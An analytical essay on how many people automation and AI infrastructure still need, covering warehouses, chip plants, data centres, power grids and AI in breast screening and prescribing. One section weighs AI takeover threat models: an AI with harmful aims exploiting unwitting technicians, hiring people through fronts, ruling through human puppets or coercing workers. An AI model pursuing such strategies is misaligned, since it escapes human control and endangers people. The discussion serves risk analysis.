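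Automated container terminals, such as those on Rotterdam's Maasvlakte, also combine driverless vehicles with a control room. The vehicles carry containers between the quay and the yard, where automatic cranes stack them. Some terminals have moved the operators of the big quay cranes from their cabs to desks. This hardly changes the amount of human work if each operator still controls one crane. The work falls when the crane does most of each lift by itself and one operator can look after several cranes.

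People also fasten and release the rods and locks that hold containers on a ship's deck. They work in narrow spaces, with fittings that differ between ships and can be rusty or stuck. A terminal owner can redesign the yard for robots but has much less control over the ships that dock there.

The people who remain at these sites have different powers to stop the machines:

| Site | Why people remain | Who can stop the work |
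|---|---|---|
| Shelf-filling robots | Inspecting products and handling unusual ones | The person feeding them, by stopping; anyone at a cell's emergency button |
| Factory with the lights off | Supplies, repairs and new products | Sensors or remote staff when the hall is empty |
| Driverless mine | Digging, repairs and road upkeep | Controllers; field staff with radio stop devices |
| Container terminal | Fastening containers, repairs and unusual lifts | Control-room staff; crane operators for their own crane |

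An emergency button at a robot cell usually stops only that cell, while a mine controller can stop the whole fleet. But the controller has to rely on instruments and cameras, so someone in the pit may see a crumbling road edge first.

### Which of these tasks have shrunk?

Much of the work left to people involves irregular objects, repairs, new products and jams, but people also do inspections. A robot arm that could lift every product in Amazon's warehouses would still need a way to recognise an expired packet or a torn box. Better cameras could do part of that, so people may do less inspection even if robot hands don't improve.

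Handling errors have been falling. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, tested software that adjusts where a robot grips a package and which suction cups it uses. Over more than two million picks in test cells modelled on Amazon's package-handling robots, the software cut failures by 20% compared with a simpler method. The size of the test makes this good evidence for similar packages, though it did not take place in ordinary operations.

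Whether a person has to step in also depends on how the robot fails. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) notes that a robot can retry a pick if the item stays undamaged in its box, but a person may have to remove an item that falls on the floor. In a week-long trial of about 17,000 picks, the paper's new method may have reduced dropped items by 41%, but it may have reduced the number of times the robot grabbed more than one item by only 2%. Grabbing more than one item causes further errors downstream.

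These improvements may not reduce people's total work. If Amazon handles twice as many items and the failure rate falls by 20%, the number of failures rises by 60%. The number falls only if the rate drops by more than half. Brady's argument can therefore hold for errors, even though the Stone Mountain forecast suggests that total staffing will fall.

Warehouses still need people to pick and pack, despite progress in automated handling. *CARVS* still described picking and packing as human work in October 2026, two years after Shreveport opened. Automation has taken over much more of the work of moving packages around a warehouse, and Project Tetromino could reduce the human work of arranging them for loading.

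Repair work has probably grown, since Amazon has more machines and almost 5,000 people have taken its apprenticeship in maintaining automated equipment since 2019. But the number of technicians doesn't show whether each robot needs less repair than it used to. Hours of repair per robot or per item would show that, and Amazon could record them in the same way as its storage rates.

There is less evidence that the work of introducing new products has changed. Hudson and colleagues designed their robot to accept products it had never seen, because Amazon constantly adds new ones. The packaging robot went through several rounds of data collection and training for one task, so a factory that often changed its products might need people to repeat some of that work.

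### Has the work moved or disappeared?

Work can move off site without disappearing. "Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop," in *Communications of the ACM*, gives an early example, from around 2019. Cognicept, a start-up in Singapore, employed 14 remote operators to help robots that had got lost or stuck. One customer, Savioke, made delivery robots for hotels and hospitals. Somebody in Singapore could look through a stuck robot's cameras and steer it, so a hotel employee didn't have to go and free it.

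Cognicept's chief executive estimated that it took 300 to 500 such robots to keep one person busy. The 60 hotel robots the company was helping would have taken up between an eighth and a fifth of one person's time, yet someone had to be available whenever one got stuck. Sharing operators among several robot companies solved that problem by moving part of the work to the shared operators and reducing the time spent waiting.

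Some of the work returned to the hotel's staff. When a drunk wedding guest took a robot to his room, the remote operator had to ask them to retrieve it. A company would miss this work if it counted only the remote operators, and would miss the operators' work as well if it counted only its own employees.

Outsourcing the work can also affect how quickly it shrinks. Helen Greiner, a co-founder of iRobot, warned that companies that outsource help for their robots lose direct knowledge of when the robots fail. If the supplier keeps the recordings, the robot's maker may go on selling machines with the same fault. Cognicept was already using its interventions to train software to solve problems before an operator had to.

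*Robots don't run themselves* (Bower, 2026) describes robot companies that divide their workforce about equally between permanent staff and temporary staff for trials, new sites and busy periods. The jobs include field technicians, remote operators and people who check quality or record training data. Bower is president of a staffing company and has a commercial interest in this arrangement, but it may account for some of the missing workers. In its documents, Amazon likewise expected Stone Mountain to depend more on temporary employees after its refit.

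To tell whether work has disappeared, one would have to compare the hours worked per unit of output before and after automation, including hours at the site, in control rooms and at suppliers. Training and engineering hours should be counted separately because one team can serve many sites. Amazon had more than 3,000 corporate and engineering employees developing its automation. Spread over 40 warehouses, that is more than 75 people each, but the same number of employees could support automation at hundreds more warehouses.

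By that standard, automation has probably eliminated a large part of the human work at Shreveport. The 160 technician jobs replace about a fifth of the other jobs removed, and adding 75 engineers would raise that share to only about 28%. This estimate leaves out suppliers' staff, but suppliers would need hundreds of people for this one site to make up the difference.

### Are specialised machines and a few people cheaper than humanoids?

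In his conversation with Cotra, Lee predicts that companies will keep pairing specialised machines with a few people. He expects them to automate 95% to 99% of a job this way, hire someone for the rest, and then expand the whole operation. Amazon's robotics team has a lower long-term target of automating 75% of the company's operations.

The shelf-filling robot supports Lee's preference for specialised machines. A person uses one hand to hold back the elastic bands and move things around, and the other to put the new item in. Hudson and colleagues gave those jobs to separate machines. People are still faster at rearranging a compartment, but the machines almost match people's overall speed because they can do their jobs at the same time.

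At Shreveport's starting wage, storing an item by hand costs about 8 cents in wages. With three robots, one person feeding them and half of another person's time spent picking up dropped items, the wage cost falls to about 4.4 cents. A humanoid that took over the feeding would save at most another 2.9 cents per item, less than the roughly 3.6 cents the specialised robots already save. Neither saving accounts for the cost of the machines.

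For now, people still feed the robots more because the job demands speed and reliability than because of the price of a humanoid. Paying someone to do it for 20 hours a day at $19.50 an hour costs about $142,000 a year, while NEO, the home humanoid, costs $20,000. Amazon would have a strong reason to buy a machine near that price if it could do the job, so the remaining savings are still large enough to attract a humanoid maker. The machine would have to inspect an item and place it on the conveyor every 5.4 seconds, and even with a 99% success rate it would make about seven mistakes an hour.

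Specialised machines can also be a bad investment. Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinated several robot arms, in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025). By February 2026 the company had stopped using it in its warehouses, though it planned to reuse the technology. A general-purpose robot might be easier to move to another job when a process changes.

Cotra expects that advantage to matter most for the tasks that are hardest to automate. She compares physical work to mental work, where programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with separate, specialised systems. Coding, conversation and essay writing later improved together when companies trained AI on a very broad range of material. If robots follow the same pattern, one model might learn hundreds of small jobs that would never justify a machine of their own. This is a reasonable argument against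 Lee's forecast, but humanoid tests so far show only the beginnings of such skills and have not yet shown that the robots cost less than human workers.

Lee also argues, less convincingly, that fast progress in robotics with very few humanoids would be a sign that people will keep an essential role. Amazon expects to halve the staff that Shreveport needs, and the robots it has described there are specialised. Cotra accepts that much of the reduction in human work could come from specialised robots. Suction arms can already pick products out of boxes, so another fixed arm with a good inspection camera might replace the person who feeds the shelf-filling robots sooner than a humanoid could.

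## How many people does AI need to keep its own chips, power and data centres running?

AI systems run on chips that wear out, in buildings that need power, cooling and repairs. People in many countries supply all of these, much as technicians keep Amazon's robots running. According to the dependence argument, AI can't do without these people. The strength of that argument depends on how many of them AI needs and how hard they would be to replace.

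### What would AI have to do by itself?

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), published in Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes what AI systems would have to do to keep copying themselves after everyone on Earth had died. They would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings, replace worn-out chips and eventually expand the whole industry. In the long run they would also have to find new raw materials and protect their equipment from dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra says they might at first grow without new hardware, by compressing themselves into smaller models so that more copies fit on the same chips.

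In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra sets out three thresholds for any sector of the economy. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines can produce anything at all in it without people. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would, and *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left. Farming uses many machines but hasn't reached adequacy, because nothing would be harvested if people stopped working. Self-sufficient AI requires at least adequacy in everything that makes and powers AI. People may not notice when AI reaches that point, since no company would hand a plant over to machines that could barely run it.

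Cotra also suggests a weaker milestone based on how many people a given population of AI systems needs and how skilled those people must be. She expects this milestone to matter more for policy. A thousand chip engineers would be much harder to replace than a thousand people who could do the work by following an AI's instructions.

### From quartz to finished chips

Companies make silicon wafers by melting purified silicon in a crucible, pulling out a single large crystal and sawing it into thin discs. The crucibles need exceptionally pure quartz, much of which comes from two mining companies around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which together employ a few hundred people. Hurricane Helene flooded the town in September 2024, and both companies stopped work. They began to restart within weeks, and their customers could draw on stocks in the meantime. A mine can therefore stop within hours of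 losing its workers, but the effect on chip plants may take months to appear.

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to etch circuits onto the wafers. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory those chips use, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains. Each company has its own suppliers. The Society for Linguistic Anthropology's *Pay No Attention to Those Engineers Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes TSMC using diamond saws from Japan and sand from Brazil and North Carolina, and specifying even the shape of its light bulbs so that no particle falls on a wafer.

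In a modern chip plant, a wafer goes through hundreds of steps over about three months. Vehicles on overhead rails move wafers between machines, and software chooses the route, so people rarely carry them. The people who remain mostly service the machines, trace faults and adjust settings.

That work limits how long a plant could run unattended, probably to days or weeks. Suppose a plant has 1,000 machines and each needs servicing once every 30 days. About 33 machines are due for service each day, so after a week without staff almost a quarter are overdue. They may keep running for a while, perhaps producing more defects. But every wafer needs many types of machine, so production stops when the last working machine of any one type fails.

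### Samsung's plan for unstaffed chip plants

Samsung wants to automate this remaining work. *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company has formed a team to develop robots for its chip plants, and that preventive maintenance is likely to be the robots' first job. *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (이, 2026) confirmed in November that the team was operating, and described its task as replacing the manual work left in already highly automated plants.

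Samsung aims to run its chip plants without staff by 2030. *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) connects this target to a costly dispute over bonuses. *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (TechNews, 2026) also links the plan to strikes, and describes a platform through which Samsung shares production data in real time with the makers of its equipment and parts. Samsung also plans to show a humanoid robot for precision manufacturing at the CES trade show in January 2027, according to *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027* (Kim, 2026).

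These plans are not evidence that a robot can yet service a lithography machine. Samsung's choice of a first target is more informative than its date because it indicates where the company still needs people. Lee likewise guessed, in his conversation with Cotra, that chip plants had probably automated most routine tasks and needed people for when a machine broke down in the middle of the night. Useful measures of Samsung's progress would be the hours of human maintenance per machine each month and the share of faults that robots fix without an engineer in the room.

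### Building the data centres

Construction takes far more people than any other stage of work on a data centre site. The 1.2-gigawatt Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has more than 5,000 workers. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* scales this up to 417,000 people for 100 gigawatts, assuming companies build it all at once. If each site takes two years and companies spread the work evenly over five years, about 40 gigawatts would be under construction at a time, which would take 167,000 people.

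The United States has about eight million construction workers and 800,000 electricians, so local shortages of specific skills are a bigger problem than the national total. CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge* warns that these shortages could delay projects and leave expensive equipment idle. In its high-growth scenario, American apprenticeship programmes would have to grow by at least half by 2030.

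Robots already do some of the heavy, repetitive jobs. At a solar site that will help power Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, ten autonomous machines drive nearly 1,000 steel piles into the ground each day, according to eWeek's *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*. They work inside marked-off areas, which makes part of the site more like a mine or a warehouse.

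Companies could take this further by assembling whole computer halls in factories, with the wiring and cooling already fitted, and delivering them in sections. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay suggests this as a way to build a gigawatt a week. It would also move work from construction sites to factories, where robots do better.

### Who repairs the machines?

Once a data centre is running, it needs few people. Meta originally promised about 500 permanent jobs at Hyperion for two gigawatts of capacity, or 250 per gigawatt. Much of its technicians' work is replacing or reconnecting parts, and they increasingly use AI to identify which ones.

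Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026), in *HardwareDx*, describe a system that Google has run for six months in more than 50 clusters of AI machines. The repair process works like this:

1. Monitoring software detects a problem and takes the machine out of service.
2. Automated tests, which last many hours, establish whether the machine is healthy.
3. If it isn't, an AI model works out which of more than 100 replaceable parts is probably faulty and prescribes a repair.
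4. A technician carries out the repair, which may only involve unplugging a part and plugging it back in.
5. The tests run again. If several repairs fail, expert technicians take over the diagnosis.

The model reduced downtime by 18.3% on machines with graphics processors and by 16.1% on those with Google's own chips, compared with Google's hand-written rules. For ordinary repairs, the technician is already close to the worker in Cotra's weaker milestone, who does the physical work while an AI supplies the knowledge. Experts still handle the hard cases and label the examples the model learns from.

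Wen and colleagues cite research in which a cluster of 100,000 graphics processors has a failure every 15 to 18 minutes, or about 88 times a day. If each repair took a technician an hour, the cluster would need 616 hours of work a week, enough for about 15 full-time technicians. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped 20 million AI chips by late 2025. At the same rate, those chips would need about 3,100 repair technicians worldwide. The real number is higher because each site needs its own people at all hours, but it is still small.

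If everybody left and each failure permanently disabled a machine with eight processors, the cluster of 12,500 such machines would lose about 0.7% of its remaining machines each day. At that rate, half would still work after 14 weeks and 1% after nearly two years. Software can clear some failures, which would slow the decline.

Failures would disrupt a large training run much sooner than you would expect from these figures, because one failed machine often halts the whole job until software or a person restarts it without that machine. Answering questions takes far fewer machines at once, so it could continue on the machines that still work. All this assumes the power and cooling keep working.

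### Robot technicians

TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarises Wired's reporting on Meta's attempts to automate the manual work. A pair of two-armed robots in Altoona, Iowa, has practised swapping network cables since June 2025. They are slower than people and work under supervision. Other robot arms restart servers or, at a site in Ohio, reseat components, a simple repair that also often fixes Google's machines.

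Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet do the dense cabling that Nvidia's GB300 systems need. One Meta worker estimated that a successful cabling robot could remove up to 80% of the work in some roles. Meta's inventory robots have trouble with corners, their greyscale cameras can't tell a green warning light from a red one, and staff have to carry some of the robots between buildings. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told Wired that she had seen many pilots but "no provable working solution".

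Microsoft has tested a similar division of work in its laboratory. Like Amazon's shelf-filling robot, the system uses a second machine to do what a person would do with the other hand. One arm holds cables aside while another plugs a transceiver into the port behind them. The robots completed the whole task in simulation and in real experiments.

Data centres could be much easier for robots to maintain if companies designed them for robots from the start. Orbital data centres are an extreme case, because technicians can't readily visit them. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes standard cartridges that dedicated machines or supervised robots could swap, and robots that could rescue other robots. The paper allows for up to 349 standard operations a year for each megawatt, or nearly one a day. At that rate, a gigawatt would need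 almost a thousand a day, along with warehouses, repair facilities and technical staff, which means much of the human work would move elsewhere.

### Power plants and the grid

A single AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, and Epoch AI puts the total capacity of AI data centres at tens of gigawatts in late 2025. The number of people needed to supply each gigawatt depends on the power source. A one-gigawatt nuclear plant typically employs 500 to 800 people, while a gas plant of that size may need only about 30, plus the crews who maintain the wells and pipelines.

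Roughly 400,000 people in the United States work in generating and delivering electricity, and average demand is about 480 gigawatts, so there are about 830 workers per gigawatt. Many of them repair lines, substations and power plants. Others work in control rooms, where they schedule plants and respond to faults. Automatic controls balance supply and demand from second to second, but control-room software can't do physical work such as clearing a fallen tree from a line.

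Some utilities now use robots on live wires. In China, robots in lift buckets strip and connect distribution lines while workers set up the equipment from the ground. The Japanese railway company JR West maintains overhead lines with a humanoid upper body mounted on a crane, which an operator in the vehicle controls through a headset. These machines keep workers away from high voltage and heights, but somebody still has to drive to the fault and direct the repair.

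An unattended grid might fail within hours if a storm or a plant failure required decisions that its automatic controls couldn't make. In calm weather, parts of it might keep running for days or weeks. Nobody has tested this on a real grid.

An AI wouldn't necessarily need the grid. Some of the largest data centres already generate power on site, often with gas turbines, though these still depend on a pipeline. Solar power needs no fuel, so most of the human work comes at the beginning. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay estimates that covering 20,000 acres with panels and batteries for a one-gigawatt data centre could take 30,000 people. With fixed panels instead of ones that follow the sun, it might take only a few thousand people and 6,000 acres. Once built, the site could run without people for much longer than a gas plant that relies on outside fuel.

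### Does AI really need tens of millions of people?

Towards the end of her conversation with Lee, Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. She offers no calculation, and says she wants a detailed map of the whole chain, with the number of people, machines and power plants at each stage.

The workforce figures in the table are approximate and cover whole companies, which also make chips for phones and cars. The unattended times are estimates, since nobody has tried leaving these stages without staff.

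| Stage | Approximate workforce | What people do by hand | Unattended time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz and wafers | 35,000, mostly at wafer makers | Mine, load furnaces, repair machines | Days, though stocks may last months |
| Chip-making machines | 130,000 at the five largest makers | Assemble, install and service | New machines stop at once |
| Chip plants | 84,000 at TSMC; 170,000 at the memory makers | Maintain machines and trace faults | Days to weeks |
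| Data-centre construction | 4,200 per gigawatt under way | Wire, weld, fit pipes | Stops almost at once |
| Data-centre operation | 250 per gigawatt | Replace parts and cables | Weeks to months, with power and cooling |
| Electricity | 830 per gigawatt of average US demand | Repair lines and plants, handle faults | Hours to weeks |

If companies have 40 gigawatts of data centres under construction and 30 in operation, these stages employ about 620,000 people. That is far below Cotra's guess of tens of millions, even though it includes everyone who makes chips for other products. To reach that guess, each of these workers would have to depend on at least 30 others who supply steel, chemicals, lorries, food and everything else.

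Spending is one way to check whether that is realistic. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay puts American investment in AI infrastructure at $400 billion a year in 2025. The average worker worldwide produces roughly $32,000 a year, so $400 billion equals the yearly output of 12.5 million workers. The average American worker produces about $185,000, so it equals the output of 2.2 million American workers.

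But some of that money is profit, including about $100 billion at Nvidia alone. Subtracting Nvidia's profit lowers the range to between 1.6 and 9.4 million workers. These workers also need food, homes and doctors. If they receive half the value of what they produce and spend all of it, counting the people who supply them doubles the total, to between about 3 and 19 million.

Cotra's guess is therefore somewhat above the range for 2025. Investment has grown since, and other countries invest too, so tens of millions could be right, but several million is at least as plausible. The estimate also includes everyone whose work currently supports AI, even those the industry could do without in an emergency, such as marketing staff and people who make phone chips.

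The number also depends on what AI has to keep doing. By the figures in the table, operating 30 gigawatts of existing data centres and their power supply takes about 32,000 people, not counting those who provide fuel and spare parts. Nearly all the other people counted make new chips or construct new buildings. An AI that only needed to keep running for another year would depend directly on far fewer people than one that was expanding.

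Better software can reduce the number of people needed per digital worker without replacing anyone. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gives a median estimate of seven million, with very wide uncertainty. The estimate is based partly on how many tokens, or pieces of text, GPT-5 needed for tasks that take people a known time. If a newer model does the same work with half the computing power, the same chips and technicians can support twice as many digital workers.

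### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not by early 2036, and possible within five years. Lee gives it a less than 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

They disagree partly about how many robots the world can build. Lee expects the first humanoid with every human ability to come 10 to 20 years before the 100 million or billion cheap, repairable ones he thinks would be necessary. Cotra asks whether one should simply extend the trend if production doubles every year. If production started at 10,000 robots a year and none wore out, doubling it every year would give about 20 million robots after ten years, more than 100 million after 13 and more than a billion after 16.

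Cotra's date is therefore compatible with annual doubling if a few million robots are enough, but not at Lee's numbers. Lee would also subtract broken-down robots from the total. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) looks for limits in factory construction times and component supply, which don't constrain the copying of software.

#### Knowledge that nobody has written down

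Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating those workers' jobs is profitable, and that future AI may learn well enough to work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error.

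Google's repair system supports her first reply. It learned from records of technicians' repairs, including failed ones, and from experts' labels. Wen and colleagues also found that experience with one type of machine transferred to new types, which made the system ready for use up to four months earlier. Samsung's platform could collect similar records from chip plants.

But server repair suits learning by trial and error, since a test shows within hours whether the repair worked. A wafer takes months to finish, and a bad setting early on may only show up as a defect at the end. Engineers measure wafers along the way, which helps, but each experiment still uses time and material. Even if an AI thinks faster than an engineer, the wafer takes just as long to go through the plant. Lee's estimate of decades therefore seems too long for an AI with good records and working plants, though quite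 possible for one that had to start without them.

#### The last person at the mine

Lee's best argument for a large number is that the sites that need people, such as a mine in Chile, are all over the world. Cotra suggests that a thousand people might do the remaining work, with millions of robots doing everything else.

Covering one position day and night takes 4.2 people, so a thousand people could cover about 240 sites with one person on duty at each. Covering 10,000 mines, factories and substations in the same way would take 42,000 people. Reaching tens of millions would require millions of such sites, or many people at each. Lee's example is strong evidence that a thousand people would be too few, but it doesn't by itself support an estimate anywhere near tens of millions. AI could also reduce the number by concentrating production in fewer places, or by sending robots that can handle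 several kinds of work.

#### Who pays for the automation?

Lee doubts that removing people from chip plants would be hugely profitable, since the plants might not run much faster without them. Cotra replies that companies want more plants, and that a shortage of trained people holds back construction outside Taiwan. Avoiding strikes is another motive, as Samsung's dispute with its union shows, though neither Lee nor Cotra mentions it.

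The incentives to automate are weaker further up the supply chain. Clara Collier, the moderator, asks who would bother to automate the thousands of small suppliers whose parts go into everything else. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do it. In her newsletter, she argues that AI companies could also buy slow suppliers and automate them. She expects regulation and habit to delay adoption in the AI industry by only a couple of years after the technology is ready. That may be right for Google's data centres, but Waymo had working cars long before it had thousands of them, and suppliers such as quartz mines may take longer because the people who run them are less keen on new technology.

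#### Routes without humanoid robots

AI might also become self-sufficient without robots that imitate human workers. Lee suspects that steel and plastic may never match the human hand. Cotra therefore considers technology closer to biology, such as tiny machines that copy themselves. A very capable AI in a data centre could direct people and robots in a laboratory to develop these machines, and a billion humanoids would then be unnecessary.

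Their forecasts differ partly because they disagree about how fast an AI smarter than any person could invent something so new. We can't learn much about this from current deployments. Experiments might take years however clever the AI designing them is, but it is hard to set an upper limit on what such an AI could do.

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024), sometimes cited for much longer timescales, concludes that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century with 2024 technology. Yamakawa got this figure by asking several language models to rate the difficulty of 21 technologies, such as self-repair and spare-parts supply, on a scale from one to five. The ratings reflect what the models had absorbed from their training text, so they are much weaker evidence than maintenance records from one chip plant would be.

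Lee's estimate of 50 years looks too long, because companies are already trying to automate the maintenance work he expected people to keep doing. Ten years looks too short for automating the complete chain, because Meta's robots still struggle with cables. Cotra says she would expect slower progress if automation doesn't take over more of the chain in the next few years. Samsung's 2030 target is one early test.

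### Does needing people restrain an AI?

Google's technicians already carry out repairs that an AI model prescribes, as part of their paid job. A technician who reconnects a cable can't see what the machine will compute afterwards, so an AI with harmful aims could benefit from this work without coercing anyone or persuading them to do anything unusual.

If it controlled money, such an AI could also hire people directly, perhaps through a company whose contractors never learned who was in charge. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that takes over one country through human puppets and then uses its power to build the robots it lacks. The post also points out that an AI could rule without any robots by enslaving people. In these cases the AI needs people throughout its rise to power, which gives it a reason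 to control them.

The size of the workforce affects how difficult that would be. Secretly coercing ten million people across dozens of countries is close to impossible, although an AI could still pay them or govern them openly. Cotra worries more about the point at which a few thousand or a few hundred people would be enough, because an AI might then manage with captives or willing helpers. A smaller workforce would also leave fewer people who could refuse.

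An AI wouldn't have to practise running chip factories in secret, which AI Impacts rightly thought it could hardly do. Samsung wants unstaffed plants, Meta wants robot technicians, and both are paying for AI to practise the work. People will notice but mostly regard it as ordinary business, so this gives little protection unless somebody also has a reason and the power to stop it.

The argument does hold against sudden extermination by an AI with a goal of long-term survival. With today's technology, killing everyone first and rebuilding the industry later would be a very bad gamble. With a solar-powered site, some capable repair robots and millions of idle chips for spares, such an AI might keep a small population of AI systems running for years. But it would have to restart mining, chip-making and every step in between before the spares ran out, using robots that can't yet wire a rack of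 Nvidia's newest machines.

Yamakawa suggests that people could delay AI's self-sufficiency to keep their physical work as leverage, but warns that an AI built to preserve itself might treat this as a hostile act. A more immediate difficulty is that chipmakers would have to cooperate, and they gain from automating. Samsung's reasons for automating also include its workers' bargaining power.

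## Where do rules keep a person in medicine, aviation and weapons?

Chip plants and warehouses keep people mainly because machines can't yet do all the work, or can't do it cheaply enough. Doctors, pilots and soldiers often stay because a rule requires them, even for tasks a machine can already do alone. In those cases, how long they stay depends on who wants to change the rule and who can block the change.

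### How many radiologists should read a mammogram?

Breast screening programmes take mammograms (breast X-rays) of women who have no symptoms. Nearly all the images are normal, but European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each one. Germany requires two independent readings, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Radiologists are already scarce, and new guidelines that extend screening to more age groups will add to their work.

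The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of this reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read each low-risk examination, and two read each high-risk one. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström et al., 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one.

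| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |

In a large randomised trial, AI-supported breast screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no significant rise in false alarms. The trial's size and design make this strong evidence that the software can safely replace many second readings in similar conditions. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) notes that the trial was limited to one country, one type of mammography machine, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists.

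The effect on missed cancers is less certain. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced fewer missed cases, but the 12% drop in interval cancers could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% drop to an 18% rise. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and it narrowly met that standard.

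Screening also found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer came to light there over the next two years. Because assignment was random, both groups should have started with about the same number of tumours, so most of the extra ones would probably have come to light more than two years later, or never. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue and sometimes never do. Two years is too short to tell how many of the extra tumours were dangerous, and so worth finding early, and how many were harmless and didn't need treatment.

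MASAI also shows how much work a programme can save while a person still looks at every image. Radiologists made about 2.07 readings per woman in the standard group and 1.15 in the AI group. The minimum would be one reading per woman, so the trial had already made most of the possible saving. To save much more, a programme would have to let some mammograms go unread by a radiologist. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the study doesn't support replacing radiologists, since at least one still reads each examination. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the trial's method.

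### Approved to work without a clinician

Regulators first let AI work without a clinician on narrower tasks. UPI (2018) reported that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, had authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. It recommends either referring the patient to an eye specialist or rescreening in 12 months. No clinician has to interpret the image, although somebody still has to take it.

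In 2022, Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British test on 82,761 X-rays, of which clinicians had judged 37,048 normal. ChestLink cleared 9,821 of those, about 12% of all the X-rays in the test, so radiologists would still have read nearly nine in ten.

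Mammography followed in September 2026. The Berlin company Vara obtained a CE mark, which allows a product onto the EU market, for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms with no radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist still reads every other examination. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that Vara's main supporting study did not test screening without a radiologist. The study, which covered 463,094 women, compared double reading with and without AI support, and the radiologists chose when to use the AI. More cancers were detected in the AI group, 6.7 per 1,000 women against 5.7.

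A CE mark lets Vara sell the software, but national guidelines determine whether a screening programme may use it this way. Vara acknowledges that some don't yet allow it. Germany would have to drop its requirement for two readings to allow it.

Vara offers a monitoring system in place of the radiologist. It tracks changes in X-ray equipment, daily performance and the rates of cancer detection and recall at each site. If these move outside set limits, it returns the site to full reading by radiologists. A site that screens 1,000 women a month might find about seven cancers. If the software began to miss a fifth of them, the site would find one or two fewer, which is within normal monthly variation. The shortfall in detection would take over a year to stand out from chance, so the system would have to catch the problem through its faster signals.

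### A chatbot that renews prescriptions

American law limits prescribing to licensed professionals. Utah has waived that requirement for Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot, which began in January 2026, as a response to shortages of doctors and the cost of seeing one.

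A patient proves their identity and answers questions about their health, and the chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It may not start new treatments, change doses or handle controlled substances. If a case is complicated, it has to pass the patient to a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out how the doctor's role shrinks:

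1. A doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. The chatbot issues renewals, and a doctor reviews them soon afterwards.
3. Doctors check a random sample.

According to Healthesystems, phase one covers 250 patients and phase two the next 1,000. Doctors are in the loop during phase one, because no prescription goes out if they do nothing. In phase two they are on the loop, and a patient may already have taken a wrong drug when the doctor sees the mistake. The state's letter and Healthesystems describe a review of every renewal in phase two, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check 10%.

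The pilot was still in phase one after seven months. In its first five months, the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. That leaves about 22 renewals per 1,000 requests that neither doctor endorsed, which would go to the pharmacy if a doctor's approval were not required.

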